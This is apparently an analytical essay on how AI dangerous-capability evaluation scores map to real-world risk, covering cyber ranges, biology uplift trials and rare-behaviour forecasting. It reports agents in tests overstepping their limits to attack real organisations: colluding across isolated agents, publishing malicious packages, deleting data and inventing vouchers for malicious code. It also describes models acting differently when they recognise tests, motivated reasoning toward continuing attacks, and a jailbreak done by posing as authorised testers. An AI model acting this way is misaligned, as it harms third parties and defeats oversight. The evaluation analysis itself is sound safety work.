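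Developers' incentives are another reason to doubt that a test score shows what a model can do. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to get a high score on an ARC-AGI benchmark. A developer has good commercial reasons to search for the best test conditions when a high score is flattering, but much weaker ones when a high score would delay a release. If developers had to publish the harness and budget for both kinds of test, outsiders could at least see whether the effort was similar.

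Testing a model again at the end of the period, with the best methods users have by then, would show how much its score had risen. The result would come too late for the decision about that model, but results from many models would give officials a track record. If 18 out of 20 models gained less than 10 points in the year after release, an official could add 10 points to the next model's score and expect to be wrong about one time in ten. She would have to be careful with old records, because newer models have gained more from large budgets than earlier ones did. Nobody seems to have published such a record for dangerous capabilities.

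The official's 40% came from a single harness that the testers didn't try to improve, so she has no good reason to accept the assumption yet. She could ask them to run the tasks again with a larger budget. At AISI's average of $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of the 100 tasks would cost about $5,000, far less than the $40 million a year that the safeguards cost users.

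## Whether test conditions resemble real conditions

With a larger budget, the official would learn more about how well the model solves these hundred tasks, but they would still be puzzles, with nobody defending the target and no penalty for setting off an alarm. To conclude anything about real attacks, she needs the **environment assumption**, which is that the features that decide success in the test also decide it in the world.

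An unrealistic test can still be informative. Failures carry over to the real world if the test is easier than real conditions in every way that matters, as in an inability argument, and successes carry over if it is harder in all those ways. Most cyber tests meet neither condition, because they are easier in some ways and harder in others.

Test conditions resemble real conditions more closely for some abilities than for others. Testers can run the same browser that victims use, so the unknown flaws GPT-6 Astra found in a hardened browser were real. An attack on a company's network is harder to reproduce in a test, because its success also depends on what the company's staff and security software do during the attack.

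### A simulated attack from start to finish

AISI's test "The Last Ones" covers a whole attack. It is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, modelled on a small company's network. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to copy data from a protected internal database. McFadyen and colleagues describe 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, in which the attacker explores the network, exploits flaws, steals login details, moves between machines, takes programs apart to see how they work and secures further access. Because the steps form a chain, the range tests both a model's individual skills and its ability to sustain a long operation.

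Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in development) had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

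With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. So the results are good evidence that these models can finish the range, but they only weakly indicate how much better one is than another.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the network, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. For the same reason, the failure was poor evidence that power stations were safe from the model. In May the newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

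AISI says its ranges are easier to attack than many real networks because they have no active defenders, lack security tools that real networks often have, and don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once it has access to the network. AISI says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

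That conclusion fits the evidence well. Some real companies have nobody watching the network either, so for them the missing defenders make little difference. For a bank with a security team, the missing defenders could make all the difference. Suppose a model finishes the range 60% of the time, and each of the 32 steps would have some chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack in a real network. If the alarms are independent and the model behaves exactly as it did in the test, its success rate is

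60% × (1 − q)³²

where q is the chance of an alarm at each step.

| Chance of an alarm at each step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 2% | 31% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

The range fixes q at zero, so its results can't be used to tell which row applies to the bank. The true figure could also be higher than the table's figures, since a model that had to avoid alarms might learn to set off fewer of them.

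There is some mixed evidence about defended networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* added defending AI agents to simulated networks and found that attackers succeeded significantly less often. AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a copy of its research platform, with the same detection systems and defences as the live version. One basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. This was only one product in one exercise, and AISI also had more advanced monitoring. Still, an official can't work out q just from learning that a company has bought security software. She also needs to know what the software notices and whether anyone responds.

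### When agents under test reached real systems

In 2026, several AI agents attacked real organisations during tests that their developers and evaluators had meant to confine to simulations. These unplanned incidents are some of the only direct evidence about how test performance carries over to real conditions.

The best-known case is from July, when OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. In its own August report, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring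 of its models' reasoning.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and in September it added a fourth case, from January. In all four cases, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records there. An internal research model got into one outside system, then stopped when it identified the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's machine after trying and failing to abandon its task.

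AISI had a similar incident in late July, in tests where it had deliberately switched on internet access. It ran seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. OpenAI (2026) also describes a separate test by Irregular in which an OpenAI model exploited a basic flaw in a real website that shared the fictional target's name.

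These cases show that models can attack real systems, not only simulations. Nobody had prepared the systems for the agents, and some of the attacks worked. But the targets weren't a representative sample, so a successful attack shows that one system was vulnerable and very little about how well others are defended. The attack on the software project failed because a maintainer stopped it, and "The Last Ones" doesn't include that kind of defender.

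The incidents also don't give a rate of harm, as the following figures show.

| Where the figure comes from | Runs with harmful or unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| Anthropic's first search of its records, all Claude models | 6 of about 141,000 | 0.004% |
| Anthropic's later simulation, Claude Mythos 5 | 123 of 150 | 82% |

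The 141,000 records are of cyber evaluations in which a model might have had internet access, but many of those models may have had no access or no reason to use it. In the simulation, by contrast, Anthropic gave the model a task with no legitimate solution and used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. The 21% figure isn't a reliable estimate even for AISI's own test. AISI found that most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and that later agents used accounts and messages it had left behind. Because the nine runs were linked, they are much weaker evidence than nine independent runs would be.

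All four figures come from tests in which testers told the model to hack something and switched off the usual filters. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets under those conditions. Anthropic ran the records of its three main incidents through the misuse filters on its released models, and the filters would have blocked all three. Even when given only the model's actions and not its instructions, the filters flagged more than 40% of its turns. The rate in ordinary use is therefore probably far lower than 21%, but nobody can calculate it from these tests. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

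The incidents still matter despite Willison's point, because if expert testers can give a powerful agent too much access, customers probably can too. AISI's staff had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and they say they didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

### Why evaluation awareness matters more for behaviour

A model that can tell it is being tested may act differently in the test. For conclusions about ability, this matters only when the model fails, because it might have failed on purpose. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can break in, even if it knew the network was a test.

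Conclusions about behaviour are more exposed. An evaluator who asks whether a model *would* attack a stranger's computer wants to know what it does when it takes the stranger to be real. Let r be the share of cases in which the model thinks it is in a test. The rate of harmful actions is then

r × (rate when it thinks it is in a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it thinks it isn't)

Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and mistakes 5% of real use for a test. If it never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested and misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise, testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, but the rate in real use will be 1.9%, 19 times as high. Running more tests would only measure the 0.1% more precisely.

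A test can also overstate the risk. If the model misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is real, its rate of misbehavior is 1.9% in the test and 0.1% in real use. Anthropic found signs of this pattern in its simulation. In every run in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake in its written reasoning. Because the environment was in fact fake, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

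Models have become more likely to mention tests in their reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. According to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo said it couldn't properly assess an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model was so strongly aware of being tested.

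A more direct measure is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with almost 100% of conversations from traditional tests, such as a popular set of programming problems. These figures aren't comparable with the 20.6%, because a model may recognise a test when asked but never mention it unprompted. They do suggest that the 95% and 5% in the example above are plausible.

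Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. AISI put an agent in a sealed environment on its research platform, with some countermeasures in place. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators.

It is also hard to tell whether a model's stated belief explains what it does. In July, Anthropic said its models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated, but it withdrew that explanation in September. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to say that it might cause harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

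The same technique gave a different result for Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company. In the unedited replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behaviour apparently depended on whether it thought it had permission, so a test that varied only how realistic the target looked would have missed this.

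Two simulations can rank models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test of very hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol often attempted a break-in and Astra never did. But AISI reported in September 2026 that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra, without its cyber filters, and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests offered different temptations, so both results may be accurate, but someone who had seen only OpenAI's would have thought Astra much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

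### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most pre-release evaluations give limited evidence of how often a model will misbehave in use, partly because the test cases are unrepresentative and recognisable as tests. A developer can instead test a new model on real requests made to the old one, rather than on invented scenarios.

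Researchers at OpenAI took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user message. A new model, not yet released, then wrote the next reply. An AI grader counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers used these rates as forecasts. After the release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compared the results. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

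The simulated conversations largely lack the signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified them as tests 5.1% of the time, close to its 5.4% for real conversations. The forecasts were fairly accurate, with a median error of 1.5-fold. For a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 times in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's usual method, which tests new models on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate of misbehavior had changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the usual method 7 times.

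The simulation did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, it was closer in 8. That is encouraging, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change. The researchers committed to their GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, but they had updated their method after the release, so these were not quite pre-release forecasts.

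The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were then the same in the simulation and in use, so remaining differences pointed to the simulated environment, such as tools that didn't work as they would for a real user. Problems with the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfectly simulated environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

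Even for ordinary chat, where the developer has records of real use and owns all the software, differences between the test and real environments caused more trouble than changes in what users asked. Tool-using agents are harder to simulate. OpenAI had another AI model, with access to the original records and files, imitate the tools' responses. A model that tried to tell these simulated runs from real ones did little better than chance.

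The official can't use this method for rare disasters. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Old conversations also don't show what users will try once a model can do something new. The forecasts cover the model's replies rather than their consequences, so she couldn't learn how many attacks succeeded from even a perfect forecast. And she would have to rely on the developer for the best data. When researchers used 100,000 public conversations instead, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

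Assessing long agent runs may also require evidence from use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviours emerged only when Anthropic used it internally under monitoring, after a 24-hour review. It argues that developers should rely more on staged release and monitoring than on pre-release tests. OpenAI has built tests from failures observed in internal use, and says that improving its models' performance on those tests made them behave more safely once deployed. This is some evidence that test results can be connected to real behaviour, provided that the test is based on behaviour seen in use.

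### Paired tests in simulated and real networks

Evaluators could check the environment assumption for cyber-attacks much as Williams and colleagues checked their simulation. They would give one model the same goal, harness and budget on a simulated network and on a real one whose owner had agreed to the attack. If the success rates matched, the simulation would have captured the conditions that affect the model's success, at least for that network. If they didn't, the evaluators could add defences to the simulation one at a time, starting with alarms and then people who respond to them, to find which ones explained the gap.

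Such a test needs more than ten runs. If the true success rates were 60% in the simulation and 30% on the real network, evaluators would need about 42 runs on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to test many networks, because 42 runs against one company reveal little about another. If several models each did about half as well on a range of real networks as on the simulated copies, the official could reasonably halve a new model's score. But if the ratio varied from nearly zero to one, no single correction would work, and she would have to ask about each kind of target separately.

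AISI's test on a copy of its own platform comes close to this design, although AISI ran it to find weaknesses rather than to compare success rates. AISI also plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, and to track how well AI-assisted security testing works on real systems. Nobody seems to have published a full paired comparison yet.

Evaluators would learn much less about behaviour from paired tests. The network's owner has to authorise the attack, and Opus 4.7's conduct depended heavily on whether it thought it had authorisation. Attacking a network with permission doesn't show what a model would do without it, and evaluators can't ethically let a model attack strangers to find out. They will have to combine tests that vary the evidence of permission with forecasts that are based on real use and checked after release.

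The official may be able to get the evidence about ability fairly soon. If she approves access for the ten vetted security firms, she could require them to test the model on networks they have permission to attack and on simulated copies of those networks. Their results would show whether the 40% overstates or understates what the model can do against defended targets, before she has to decide on a wider release.

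## Whether a model's ability becomes harm in use

Tests by the ten security firms would show the official what skilled professionals can do with the model. A wider release would give the model to people with different skills, equipment and intentions. To estimate the harm they might do, she needs **deployment assumptions** about who will use the model and how often, what else they would need to cause harm, and which safeguards will hold.

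Biology is a good field for seeing how much these assumptions matter, because researchers have evaluated models from about the same time with both written tests and laboratory experiments.

### A written test of virology

OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), a troubleshooting test from the non-profit SecureBio. The experts answered questions from their own specialities. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, they averaged 22%, and the latest models in spring 2026 scored between 55% and 61%.

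The scoring rule exaggerates the gap between the models and the experts. The models know more, but not two or three times as much. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one. Suppose a question has six statements. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, will get about 23% of such questions right. Someone who judges each correctly 91% of the time will get about 57% right.

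Scores on the test aren't always comparable either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions but gives results for only the 107 that don't need images. It also cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

Zhang and colleagues then gave several leading models to novices, people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, who had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Across eight sets of biology problems, they were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On the virology test, those with the models scored 28%, a little above the experts' average.

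However, the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. The novices must sometimes have asked the wrong question or rejected a good answer. The study was also small, since only ten people did the written tasks.

### Patients who did worse than their chatbots

Andrew Bean and colleagues found a larger gap between models and their users in a randomized study of medical advice. They gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some participants used one of three language models, and the others used whatever source they liked.

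When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than people without the models.

The models had the relevant knowledge, but users missed out on much of it because they left out important details and didn't always recognise the right suggestion when a model made it. Bean and colleagues also had AI models play the patients, a much cheaper way to run the study, but the simulated patients' results didn't predict the real users' failures. An evaluator who uses simulated novices to test for dangerous capabilities could likewise misjudge how real novices would perform.

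Someone planning an attack may persist for months, whereas Bean's participants were volunteers given invented illnesses and had little reason to. The gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it could therefore be smaller for criminals, but researchers can't recruit criminals to measure it.

### A trial in the laboratory

Laboratory work adds another difficulty, because users have to carry out the advice by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. The participants had eight weeks of four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025,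 without the usual safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the success rate with models could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

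The partial results suggest that models helped somewhat. People with models did better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis designed after the trial, and estimated that models made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have had no effect or even made success less likely, but a very large increase is unlikely.

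The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because participants had only four hours of training in using models, couldn't study between sessions and had no special software built around the models. Two fifths of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

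The result is also a poor guide to 2026 models. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, according to a post by a METR researcher who had worked on the trial (METR, 2026).

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* gives a more specific reason to expect a different result now. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, published this analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks in November 2026. One task began with choosing materials and a method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original records showed that 56 people in the model group requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the manual work.

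Many of the 56 had requested several wrong items along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the manual stage could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

The models had often given bad advice about the choice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested any materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been better at the manual work. But it shows how better models could help novices even if their manual skills were no better.

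*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) also argues that biosecurity specialists may be relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The warning is reasonable, but only a new trial can show how much that inexperience still holds attackers back. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

In a post, METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of written biology tests. METR considers a shortage of people who can run the trials a bigger obstacle than money.

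### From the trial to the risk of an outbreak

Even a perfect trial would measure only how well people do laboratory tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biology experts what the trial would find and how its results should affect estimates of risk. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without models and 27% with them. Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do and greatly overestimated how much the models would help.

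The forecasters also estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the trial's results, and 0.2% among the 65 who answered again afterwards.

Parry and colleagues then asked about hypothetical future trials. The median risk estimate rose to 0.7% for a trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, and to 1.3% for one in which half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks.

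These answers fit a simple sum. Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of the risk have nothing to do with novices, and that another 0.1 points rise in proportion to novices' success. When success goes from 5% to 25%, the total is

0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7%

and when it goes to 50%, the total is 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers imply that a fivefold rise in novices' success would only about double the risk, because much of the risk comes from elsewhere.

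This mapping from a trial to a risk is still opinion, but it starts from a measurement of what people can do, and it can improve as the trials do. The forecasters' estimates of the outbreak risk also moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

### Rare behaviour across millions of uses

Most users will never try to make a weapon, but a model with enough users will produce even very unusual replies. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each made ten requests a week, a reply that occurs once in a million requests would occur about 7,000 times a week. A test with 1,000 requests would have a 99.9% chance of missing it.

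A test that produces no dangerous replies can't rule out rates of such replies much lower than one in the number of requests tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same requests. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produced a safe reply once might produce a dangerous one in 1 of 10,000 further tries. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a dangerous reply for every request in the test, then look at how quickly it rises among the riskiest requests.

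They first convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises as p rises. Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. If ψ(n) is the score that only 1 request in n exceeds, then

log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

and therefore

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The slope a is negative, so the score rises with n. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, calculate ψ(n) for the number of requests they expect after release, and convert it back into a probability:

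p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore multiplies −log p by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest 1 request in 100 produces dangerous instructions once in a million tries, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 produces them once in 10,000. The fraction is then two thirds, and the method gives the following forecasts.

| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest request produces the behaviour on one try |
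|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the results of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For the riskiest request, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was about 50-fold because some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests had an average error of about 250-fold. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

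They also forecast the chance that at least one reply in the whole deployment would contain the dangerous text:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p belongs to a different request. Starting from 1,000 requests, the typical error was about 20-fold. These experiments mostly measured the probability of one exact piece of text, which is cheap to calculate. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and checked them for a key word, the typical error for the riskiest request was only about 1.5-fold.

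A 20-fold error is too large for deciding whether safeguards are worth $40 million a year, but it may be acceptable to a developer who wants to know whether a failure is likely to appear in the first week or hardly ever.

Attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, but Jones and colleagues assume that people will make the same kinds of request after release as in the test. Their experiments also covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular service may be a million times larger than the test. Finally, their method counts replies and doesn't measure the harm that people do with them.

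### What misuse reports leave uncounted

Developers can see some of what people do with their models. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

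The attackers split the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude they worked for a security company doing authorised tests. Claude sometimes gave them false results, such as login details that didn't work.

In the laboratory trial, novices had to understand the models' advice and carry it out by hand, whereas Claude Code could attack the networks itself. The gap between what a model can do and what its user can do with it is therefore probably much smaller for hacking than for biology. The novices' poor results alone aren't enough reason for the official to reduce her model's 40%.

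A few months before the report on GTG-1002, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Bengio and colleagues also cite analyses by AI companies indicating that groups associated with states use AI tools in their cyber operations.

But the official can't get a rate of harm from such reports. They cover only campaigns a developer noticed and chose to disclose, so they miss attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers, where no developer can watch them. The reports also rarely show how much damage the victims suffered, or what the attackers would have achieved without AI. GTG-1002 might have broken into the same organisations with more staff and a few more months. The number of reported cases can also rise because a developer has become better at finding them.

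Developers could estimate how many misuse campaigns they miss. Suppose a company hires testers to run 50 mock campaigns through ordinary accounts, without warning the staff who look for misuse, and the staff catch 20, or 40%. If they also caught eight real campaigns that year, the true number was probably around 20. The estimate would be too low if real criminals hide better than the testers, but still more useful than the count of eight alone.

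### How safeguards and defenders change the estimate

A safeguard's success rate on single requests can be very different from its success rate against a persistent attacker. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests. An attacker who can keep rewording his request will almost certainly get an answer eventually. Now suppose the developer also closes his account after half of the blocked requests. His chance of getting an answer before he loses the account is

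0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 18%

An attacker can open another account, so the risk also depends on how carefully the developer checks new customers. An attacker who needs 20 useful answers will have a harder time than one who needs a single answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards, though they were using models from 2025 and earlier.

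The value of safeguards also depends on what else the attackers could use. In the official's earlier example, criminals made 100 attempts a year, and the model raised their success rate from 2% to 5%. Suppose safeguards keep the model from being used in four fifths of those attempts. If the criminals have no alternative, the release adds 3 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.6 with them, so the safeguards prevent 2.4. But if the criminals can already download another model that gives them a 4% success rate, the release adds only 1 successful attack a year without safeguards and 0.2 with them, so the same safeguards prevent 0.8.

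RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop people from trying to develop weapons with AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. It recommends combining access limits, screening of orders for dangerous ingredients, misuse detection, and deterrence and response. If each of these four layers independently stopped half of all attempts, about 6% would get past all of them. An attacker with a downloaded model avoids the two layers the developer controls, access limits and misuse detection, so 25% of such attempts would succeed. Screening orders still helps, because the attacker needs the ingredients whichever model they use.

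If only the ten firms have access, the official needs to worry less about the general public and more about dishonest employees and thieves. But then hospitals and small companies can't use the model to find their own weaknesses.

Defenders' use of the model could cancel some or all of the harm. In the official's example, successful attacks would rise from two a year to five. If defenders used the model to repair flaws and prevented 60% of those five, the number would return to two. If the model also attracted enough new criminals to double the number of attempts, defenders would have to prevent 80% of the resulting ten attacks to return to two.

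In biology, the defensive benefits may take longer. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its aims is to help discover medicines and vaccines. These might eventually reduce the damage from an outbreak, but they can't yet justify a lower risk estimate for a model released this year.

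### When the assumptions expire

A mapping from scores to risk needs at least the following deployment assumptions.

| What the mapping assumes | What could make it out of date | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| How well likely attackers can use the model | People gain practice, or someone builds easier software | Repeated trials with new participants |
| What else they need, and whether they can get it | Equipment, materials or expert help become easier to obtain | Supplier and screening records, criminal investigations |
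| How many attackers get useful help despite the safeguards | Someone publishes a way round them, or steals the model | Mock campaigns, repeated after each change |
| How many people will try, and how often | The developer widens access or cuts the price | Usage records, with an estimate of undetected misuse |
| What attackers could do without this model | Another developer releases a similar one | The same trial with the alternatives |
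| How well defenders will protect themselves | Attackers adapt, or defenders repair more flaws | Incident records that include failed attacks |

A developer can measure some of these before release and others only afterwards, but none of the measurements will stay accurate for long. The models changed during the eight-week laboratory trial. The formula for applying a trial's results to a different mix of users can correct for a larger share of novices, but it can't show whether novices are now better at using models than those in the trial were.

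The official could therefore approve the ten firms' access for a limited time and check the assumptions again before renewing it. She could also end the approval early if someone stole the model or published a way around its safeguards.

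## Whether the mapping is a definition, a convention or an empirical claim

Before the official renews the firms' access, her colleagues propose a simpler system in which any model that scores at least 35% on the cyber benchmark counts as "high-risk" and its developer must add safeguards. Her model scored 40%, so it is high-risk. But it isn't obvious what she has learned, because "a model that scores at least 35% is high-risk" could be a definition, a decision or a prediction about harm.

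Nagel considered the same three readings of the link between temperature and molecular energy. The comparison is useful because a definition, a convention and an empirical claim each need a different kind of defence. Nobody seems to have applied the philosophy of bridge laws to AI evaluations before, so critics have not yet tested the comparison.

### Three readings of "high-risk"

If "high-risk" only means "scores at least 35%", the rule is true by definition. No record of attacks could refute it, so the official can't learn anything about attacks from it. If she substitutes the definition for the word, "this model needs safeguards because it is high-risk" becomes "this model needs safeguards because it scored at least 35%", and she still has no reason to care about 35%. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula, adding the definition to the assumptions A makes the conclusion I follow from the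 score, but only because I is now another way of stating the score.

Nagel rejected this reading for temperature because the word already had an established meaning. "Risk" has one too, and most people who hear that a model is high-risk will think it could well cause serious harm.

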